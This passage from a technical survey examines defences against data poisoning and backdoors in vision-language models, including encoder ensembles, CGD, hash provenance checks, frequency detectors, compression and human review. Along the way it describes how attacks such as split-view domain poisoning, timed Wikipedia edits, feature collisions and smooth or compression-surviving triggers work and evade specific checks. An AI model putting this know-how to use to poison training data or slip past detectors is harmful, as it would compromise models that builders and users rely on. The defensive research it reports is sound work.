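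Fares and colleagues recommend averaging over several encoders to guard against such a match. Averaging kept the check from the worst result, but it was less accurate than any of the four unaffected encoders. In all eight tests, which covered four models and two attacks, the best single encoder did better than the average. That encoder was RN50 in seven of the tests. A builder can't know in advance which encoder will be best against an unknown attack, so the average may still be the safer choice.

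An adaptation for training data could use a clean auditor with the target's encoder to write the captions and a different encoder to compare the images. It should then catch the same kinds of poison as the disagreement rule, including collisions and disguised mismatches, but false alarms and processing time would be serious problems. At the average's false-positive rate of 13 percent, a corpus of 17 million images would lose 2.2 million clean ones. MirrorCheck takes about 15 seconds per image, so one machine would need roughly eight years to process the corpus.

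### CLIP and a suspect classifier

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, tested a combination on training data, though for image classifiers. Their method, CGD, first trains a classifier on the suspect dataset. For each image $x_i$ with label $y_i$, it then calculates how surprising the label is to a given model:

$$S_i = -\log p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

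CGD scores each image's label by the negative natural logarithm of its predicted probability, so a label with a probability of 0.9 has a score of 0.11, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a score of 4.6. It calculates this score once with CLIP and once with the partly trained classifier. A high score from CLIP suggests that the label is wrong. An unusually low score from the classifier suggests that the classifier has learned an easy shortcut, such as a trigger. CGD flags the images with the highest CLIP scores and those with the lowest classifier scores.

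This is an any-objection rule, but the two checks use different evidence. The classifier's score can expose triggers in correctly labelled images. A panel of vision-language auditors would miss these triggers, however many encoders it had, because none of the auditors has trained on the poisoned data.

CGD then fine-tunes the classifier on the images it treats as clean and trains it to stop predicting the given labels of flagged images. CLIP's predictions guide the classifier toward better answers. Across 11 attacks on CIFAR-10, this reduced average attack success from 97.2 to 0.2 percent and raised accuracy on clean images from 91.7 to 93.2 percent.

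These figures measure the whole procedure, not just the filter. Fine-tuning the poisoned classifier only on the images that CGD considered clean left average attack success at 86.3 percent. Training a new classifier on those images might have worked better, since it would have started without a backdoor. The filter also keeps only about 70 percent of the dataset as clean, a larger loss than in the five-auditor example, although most of the attacks poisoned 5 percent of the dataset. The clean-label attacks used a poisoning rate of 50 percent, which may have made their triggers easier to find. None of the 11 attacks was a feature collision.

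The choice of encoder mattered less for CGD than for TraceGuard. Average attack success was 2.3 percent when SigLIP replaced CLIP and 1.5 percent with ImageBind, which handles several kinds of input. The team also gave CGD a CLIP model backdoored with the same trigger and target class as the poison. Attack success was still only 0.1 percent, because the classifier's score exposed the trigger when CLIP's could not.

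The second check didn't always compensate for CLIP's poor accuracy. On SVHN, a set of digit photographs, CLIP correctly identified only 13.4 percent of the images, little better than the 10 percent expected from guessing. After CGD had run, the BPP attack still succeeded every time, though the Blend attack's success rate fell to 0.1 percent.

For instruction data, a builder could compare the surprise of each response under a clean auditor and under a partly trained target. This would be harder with long responses than with class labels, because fluent, predictable text has low surprise even without a trigger.

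### Second encoder or clean second model

*Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies a backdoor that lets an attacker choose the model's caption after training. It proposes consistency checks with several encoders for images that users submit to a finished model, but does not test them. Its measurements suggest that, for this kind of attack, a clean second model may matter more than a different encoder.

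In one study, researchers fine-tuned LLaVA-1.6 on poisoned data with its encoder frozen. When they added faint triggers to new photographs from one image set, the model gave the attacker's caption for 86 percent of them. A clean model did so for fewer than 2 percent of images with triggers of this kind. A clean copy of LLaVA-1.6 would therefore probably disagree with the poisoned one on such images, even though their encoders are identical.

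This check is possible only after the target has trained on the poison, and the builder must be sure the second model is clean. If both models had trained on the same poisoned collection, they might give the same wrong caption. The team's faint triggers worked on 74 to 80 percent of images across poisoned versions of LLaVA, Qwen-VL and MiniGPT-v2, so models with different designs might still agree.

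### Whether weak checks add up

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested three combined defences for image classifiers. These defences resemble the rules for auditors. The first compared a classifier's predictions for the original image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy, and flagged the image if the predictions differed too much. The second combined the votes of a general classifier and several specialist classifiers. The third flagged an image if any of three detectors did.

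The developers of the first defence had reported high accuracy against attackers who didn't know about it. A simplified version that compared only the original and the smoothed image was 98.8 percent accurate on handwritten digits and 87.5 percent on CIFAR-10. Attackers who know how a combined defence works can often get past all its parts with small alterations, as He and colleagues found for all three defences. However, CGD did well in its developers' own tests against such attackers.

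They also measured how often an image made to evade one of three detectors evaded the others. All three monitored the same CIFAR-10 classifier. The first was a network that separated clean images from altered ones, the second did the same using the classifier's inner layers, and the third checked for unusual features in the classifier's last hidden layer.

| Detector the image was made to evade | Evades the image detector | Evades the inner-layer detector | Evades the feature detector |
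|---|---|---|---|
| Image detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Inner-layer detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feature detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

The value of an additional check depends heavily on which check the attacker already planned for. The image detector would catch 79 percent of the images made to evade the feature detector, but the feature detector would catch only 4 percent of the images made to evade the image detector. The two detectors are the same in both cases, so the number of auditors, or even of different encoders, is a poor guide to the protection they give.

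*ATHENA* (2020) supports using larger and more varied ensembles. Each of its weak defences applies a different transformation, such as a rotation, to the training images and trains a separate classifier on the result. Their predictions are then combined by a rule such as a majority vote. No set of two or three transformations worked against every kind of attack, but the defences in larger and more diverse sets could compensate for one another's weaknesses. This is consistent with the results on smaller combinations but hard to apply to auditing. Running dozens of small classifiers is practical, but that many vision-language models with truly different encoders would be difficult to find and expensive to run.

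### Targets with several encoders

The target itself may contain more than one encoder, like the LLaVA models retrained on mixtures of CLIP and DINOv2 features. With $F_1$ and $F_2$ as the two encoders and features in the same space, a mixture has the form

$$Z(x) = \alpha F_1(x) + (1-\alpha) F_2(x)$$

Suppose an attacker makes a collision for $F_1$ alone. Using the earlier numbers, $F_1$ gives the image the features (0.95, 0.31) and $F_2$ gives it (0.10, 0.995), where the second number measures resemblance to the text. An equal mixture of the two is (0.525, 0.653), which has a cosine similarity of 0.78 to the text. The poison should be weaker because the image no longer has the typical features of the concept under attack. But it is harder to detect with an auditor that uses the same mixture. At a pass mark of 0.5, that auditor would keep the pair, while an auditor with $F_1$ alone would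 score it 0.31 and reject it.

Copying the target's whole vision system into the auditor may therefore hide a conflict that one of its encoders would reveal. It would be safer to use a separate auditor for each encoder and drop a pair if any auditor rejects it. If two auditors each independently reject 5 percent of clean pairs, this would discard 9.75 percent of them.

Separate auditors matter more if the target receives the two sets of features side by side instead of mixed. A disguised mismatch made for $F_1$ does little harm to a target that has only $F_1$. But in a target with both encoders, $F_2$ still supplies the true content of the image, and the language model may learn to connect that content with the false text. An auditor with $F_2$ should reject the pair, which an auditor with $F_1$ would keep. These predictions follow from the geometry of the example, and testing them would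 require training such a target on both kinds of poison.

A builder could also look for disagreement between the target's encoders without generating descriptions, by measuring how many of an image's nearest neighbours the two encoders share. An image of a salad that collides with burgers under $F_1$ would have burgers as its nearest neighbours under $F_1$ but salads under $F_2$, so the overlap would be close to zero. Clean photographs can also have low overlap, particularly if they show something rare, so the builder would need clean images from the same sources to set a sensible threshold.

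## Checks that use no neural network

Combining several auditors still leaves every verdict dependent on image features that a network learned from data. A builder can avoid such features by tracing where a file came from, measuring statistics of its raw pixels, or compressing every image to try to damage hidden alterations. These checks should fail for different reasons than a vision encoder does, but they help only if the poison leaves something they can measure or damage.

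### Provenance

Many large image-text datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. The image at an address can change after the dataset's maintainer collects it and before a user downloads it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that exploits this, called split-view poisoning. The attacker buys an expired domain that hosted some of the images and puts different images at the old addresses. In 2023, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million image-caption pairs, for $60 a year. In a simulated attack on that collection, replacing 1,000 images made a newly trained CLIP model misclassify a chosen image 60 percent of the time.

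A cryptographic hash, a short code that a program computes from a file's bytes, prevents this attack. Let $x$ be the file that the maintainer collected and $x'$ the file that a user downloads. The maintainer publishes $h = H(x)$, where $H$ is a function such as SHA-256, and the user keeps the image only if

$$H(x') = h$$

Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash, so a match shows that the user has the maintainer's file, but not that the file was clean. If an attacker posts a Shadowcast image and the maintainer then collects it, the maintainer publishes the poisoned file's hash, and every user who checks that file against it gets a match.

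An attacker can also time a change to the moment when data is copied. Wikipedia regularly publishes copies of all its articles, and a program copies them in a predictable order. A malicious edit made just before the program reaches an article stays in the published copy, even if a moderator reverts it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia's articles this way if Wikipedia had not blocked or slowed the edits. They suggest delaying each copy's release so that moderators' corrections can be added. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits that moderators catch from 50 to 90 percent. This defense depends on a person noticing the edit, which is unlikely if the alteration is invisible.

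Exact hash checks also reject many harmless files. Of the 3.3 million images in the CC3M collection in 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. A builder who required a match would discard 62 percent of the available images, many of them probably just resized or saved again. A perceptual hash, which is designed to stay the same after small changes, would keep more of them. But an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's.

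Domain ownership records can narrow the search for poisoned images. To check whether anyone had already used split-view poisoning on CC3M, Carlini and colleagues looked for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. Among domains with more than ten images, comparing the images' appearance turned up one suspect, a domain reseller that returned an advertisement for every image. Comparing exact hashes turned up two more, but both had the same owner as before and their registrations had only lapsed. All three were false alarms, but three domains are far easier to investigate than 1.8 million changed files. This search would miss an attacker who had owned the domain from the start.

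After the researchers warned the maintainers, six datasets, including CC3M and LAION-400M, began publishing SHA-256 hashes of their images. The hashes help only if the download software checks them. Two older collections of face photographs already had hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each collection verified them.

A signed content credential can extend the record back to the image's creation. A camera, editing program or publisher attaches a statement about how the image was made, then signs the statement and the image's hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify that neither the statement nor the image has changed since. The builder still has to decide whether to trust the signer, because an attacker can sign a poisoned photograph too. A missing credential is little evidence of tampering, since many ordinary images have none.

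None of these checks depends on what the image looks like, so their errors and an encoder's have no common cause. But an independent check helps only if it catches some of the poisoned pairs. If the attacker poisoned every image before the maintainer recorded its hash, the hash check misses every poisoned pair. Then $m_2 = 1$ in the formula for joint misses, the correlation term is zero, and the share that passes both checks is $m_1$, the same share the auditor would have missed alone.

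### Noise and frequency

Altering an image can leave traces in its pixels that have little to do with what the image shows. A program can look for these traces in the noise residual, which is the image minus a smoothed copy of itself. Suppose the residual of a clean photograph typically varies by 3 brightness levels out of 255, and an alteration adds independent changes of about 4 levels. The combined variation is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$ levels. A rule that flags anything above 4.5 would catch the alteration, but it would also flag an unaltered, grainy night photograph whose residual naturally varies by 5 levels.

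A regular pattern is easier to find in the image's frequency spectrum, which represents the image as a sum of waves. Low frequencies correspond to gradual changes in brightness and high frequencies to changes from one pixel to the next. For a row of eight pixels, the value at the highest frequency is

$$A = x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - x_4 + x_5 - x_6 + x_7 - x_8$$

The next table shows what happens to $A$ when an attacker alternately adds and subtracts one brightness level.

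| Row | Pixel values | $A$ |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 120, 121, 120, 119, 120, 121, 120, 119 | 0 |
| With the pattern | 121, 120, 121, 118, 121, 120, 121, 118 | 8 |

Each pixel changes by only one level, but all eight changes add up in $A$, while the row's own variation cancels out. The effect grows with the size of the image. In a square image 336 pixels wide, a one-level checkerboard contributes 336² = 112,896 to the corresponding value in the spectrum. If the pixels otherwise vary randomly by about 5 levels, that variation contributes about 5 × 336 = 1,680, so the checkerboard's contribution is about 67 times as large.

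Many backdoor triggers in 2021 left traces in an image's high frequencies. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (Zeng, Park and colleagues, 2021) compared the spectra of clean images with those of images that contained various triggers. The high frequencies were weak in clean images, and all the triggers strengthened them. The reason depended on how the attacker had made the image. For example, a pasted patch has sharp edges, and blending two unrelated photographs makes neighbouring pixels differ more.

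The researchers then trained a classifier to distinguish the spectra of clean images from those of images they had altered with random blocks, noise, shadows or blended pictures. It detected 98.5 percent of images with triggers on average, though it had not been trained on any of those triggers. The classifier is itself a neural network, but it takes the spectrum as input and shares neither weights nor training data with CLIP.

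Half the test images were clean, so the false-positive rate is $1 + r - 2a$, where $a$ is the accuracy and $r$ is the detection rate. The table gives the results for a watermark trigger. GTSRB contains photographs of traffic signs, and PubFig contains photographs of faces.

| Training images | Test images | Triggers detected | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 99.99% | 2% |
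| PubFig | PubFig | 100% | 1% |
| GTSRB | GTSRB | 100% | 12% |
| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | 99.99% | 63% |
| CIFAR-10, then a small GTSRB sample | GTSRB | 100% | 17% |

The classifier's false-positive rate rose from 2 to 63 percent on a different kind of image. Further training on 100 clean and 100 altered traffic signs reduced it to 17 percent, but detection of the blended trigger fell from 96 to 46 percent. In a corpus of 17 million images, like FineVision, a 2 percent rate would flag about 340,000 clean images, and a 63 percent rate would flag about 10.7 million.

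These figures come from uniform benchmark collections, and ordinary web images may be harder because they can contain strong high frequencies for innocent reasons. JPEG compression can leave a faint grid at the edges of its 8-by-8-pixel blocks. Sharpening, captions and logos all strengthen high frequencies, and charts and scanned pages are full of sharp edges. The switch from CIFAR-10 to traffic signs is the closest of these tests to a mixed corpus, and it gave the worst false-positive rate. A builder would need to measure the false-positive rate separately on clean images from each source, including compressed and edited ones.

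Zeng and colleagues also designed a smooth trigger without high-frequency traces. When the trigger was in 10 percent of the training images, the attack succeeded 97 percent of the time. Training the detector on one simpler smoothed pattern didn't help it find the new trigger. After training on the new trigger, the detector was 82 percent accurate on it and caught 89 percent of images with other smoothed triggers. So the method can be extended to smooth triggers, but the defender has to anticipate them.

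More recently, Prodhan, Hasan and Bhuiyan (2026), in *FreqDoor*, attacked vision-language models with a faint trigger, spread over the whole image by changing the strength of some of its frequencies. In each of three models, the trigger succeeded on at least 98 percent of captions for one photograph collection. The attacker in this study controls the training and poisons 40 percent of the pairs, so the result doesn't show that a few planted pairs would be enough. None of the three detectors they tested examines the image's own spectrum. Despite its name, one of them, Spectral Signatures, looks for outliers among the model's internal features. It caught between 4 and 12 percent of the images with the trigger at a false-positive rate of 5 percent. It is therefore still unknown whether a check of the images' frequencies would do better.

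### Compression and resizing

A builder can also compress or resize every image before training to try to weaken the poison without identifying it. JPEG compression converts each block of pixels into frequencies, divides each value by a fixed step and rounds the result to a whole number. With a step of 20, a change from 2 to 9 disappears because both values round to zero. But a change from 9 to 12 becomes a change from 0 to 20, because 12 rounds up to one full step. An attacker who accounts for the rounding can favour changes that survive it.

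Xu and colleagues tested this defence on Shadowcast by compressing all the training images. The attack remained effective in three of its four tasks, and simulating the compression while making the poison raised the success rate in most cases. The researchers also tested random resizing and cropping during training, which developers often use to help a model generalise. The attack still worked in all four tasks, and it became stronger when the attacker applied the same random changes while making the poison.

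Prodhan and colleagues applied compression and blur at a different stage, to images that users submit to a model that already has a backdoor. The table gives attack success rates for captions of the same photograph collection.

| Model | No defence | JPEG compression | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 99.6% | 64.0% | 61.5% |
| InstructBLIP | 99.8% | 64.0% | 75.9% |
| LLaVA | 98.4% | 53.2% | 8.5% |

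Blur nearly stopped the attack on LLaVA but left it mostly intact on InstructBLIP. A setting that protects one model may therefore not protect another, even against the same kind of trigger.

Image owners use similar alterations to discourage unauthorised training. In *To See is Not to Learn*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026) present a method that adds faint changes to an owner's images and short triggers to the accompanying texts, so that a model fine-tuned on them does worse on clean data. They report that the effect survives image transformations and attempts to remove the alterations. If this holds generally, a builder who collects such images can't rely on compression to make them harmless.

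Compression can also become a check. Let $C(x)$ be a compressed copy of image $x$. The builder computes the target encoder's features for both versions and measures their similarity:

$$s(x) = \cos\big(F(x),\, F(C(x))\big)$$

Compressing an ordinary photograph of D might move its features from (0.10, 0.995) to (0.14, 0.99), which gives a similarity of 0.999. Compressing a fragile feature collision might move its features from (0.95, 0.31), close to O, back to (0.30, 0.95), close to D. The similarity is then only 0.58, so the builder can flag the image.

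The check would miss a collision that survives compression. If the features only move to (0.90, 0.44), the similarity is 0.99. Because Shadowcast still worked in three tasks after compression, many of its images probably kept features close to those of O. The check might be more useful in the fourth task, where compression weakened the attack. This is an inference, since Xu and colleagues didn't measure how far each image's features moved.

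Also, the check exposes a fragile collision only when it uses an encoder that the collision affects, such as the target's own. With an unrelated encoder G that the alteration doesn't affect, both versions have features close to D, so their similarity is high and the builder finds nothing. The check should therefore not count as an independent second opinion. It resembles the defence that compared a classifier's predictions for an image and a smoothed copy. Attackers who knew about that defence could get past it.

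### What an attacker can do about a known check

A hash or a simple frequency test fails for different reasons than an encoder does, so on ordinary data its errors should overlap less with an auditor's errors than a second auditor's would. Protection against an attacker depends on whether any working pairs pass both checks. The smooth trigger, the images that match a perceptual hash and the poison made to survive compression were each designed against a particular defence.

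Evasion can still have drawbacks for the attacker. When Zeng and colleagues smoothed ordinary triggers, the attacks succeeded only about 76 percent of the time on average, and the poisoned models became less accurate on clean images. The trigger designed to be smooth avoided most of this loss.

Some poisoned data leaves no sign of tampering in the pixels. An attacker can pair an unaltered photograph of a burger with a false text about salad, or use an ordinary object as the trigger. Checking the text may still help. In tests by Li and colleagues, counting repeated phrases found 58 percent of the Concept-Guided Backdoor pairs at a 5 percent false-positive rate.

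The table compares the traces that different kinds of poison leave. Except in the first row, the hash entries are for images that the attacker poisoned before the maintainer recorded their hashes.

| Kind of poison | Hash | Noise or frequency | A person looking at the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image replaced after collection | Mismatch | Depends on the new image | Notices if image and text disagree |
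| Feature collision | Match | Possible trace | Finds nothing wrong |
| Pasted patch as a trigger | Match | Usually a trace | Often sees the patch |
| Smooth trigger | Match | Little high-frequency trace | May see nothing |
| False text with an ordinary photograph | Match | No trace | Notices the error |
| Ordinary object as a trigger, with a true text | Match | No trace | Finds nothing wrong |

### Human inspection

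People can be misled, but not by the flaws of a CLIP encoder. Human inspection complements an auditor that shares the target's encoder, because a person can catch disguised mismatches and the auditor can catch feature collisions.

Xu and colleagues call their poisoned pairs undetectable by human inspection, but participants in the human study they describe rated whether the poisoned models' answers were coherent and relevant to the images, not whether any training image looked altered. The claim is plausible because no colour value changes by more than 8/255. Still, a trained reviewer who enlarged the images or compared them with the originals might do better than someone looking at a pair briefly. When people reviewed altered images from the logo attack on text-to-image models, they rarely identified them as altered.

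Time is the larger obstacle. At ten seconds per image, a reviewer would need about 10 hours for the 3,550 pairs, 50 of them poisoned, in a Shadowcast experiment. Reviewing 17 million images would take about 47,000 hours, or more than 23 years of full-time work for one person. Reviewing a random sample is faster but likely to miss rare poisoned pairs. If 50 of a million pairs are poisoned, a reviewer who inspects 1,000 at random has about a 5 percent chance of seeing any of them.

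Reviewers are more useful if other checks choose which pairs they inspect. A changed hash on a recently sold domain gives them a specific file to compare with an archived copy, and an unusual peak in the spectrum indicates what kind of pattern to look for. If an auditor with the target's encoder describes a burger where the reviewer sees a salad, the reviewer should still treat the pair as suspect, even though the text matches the photograph.
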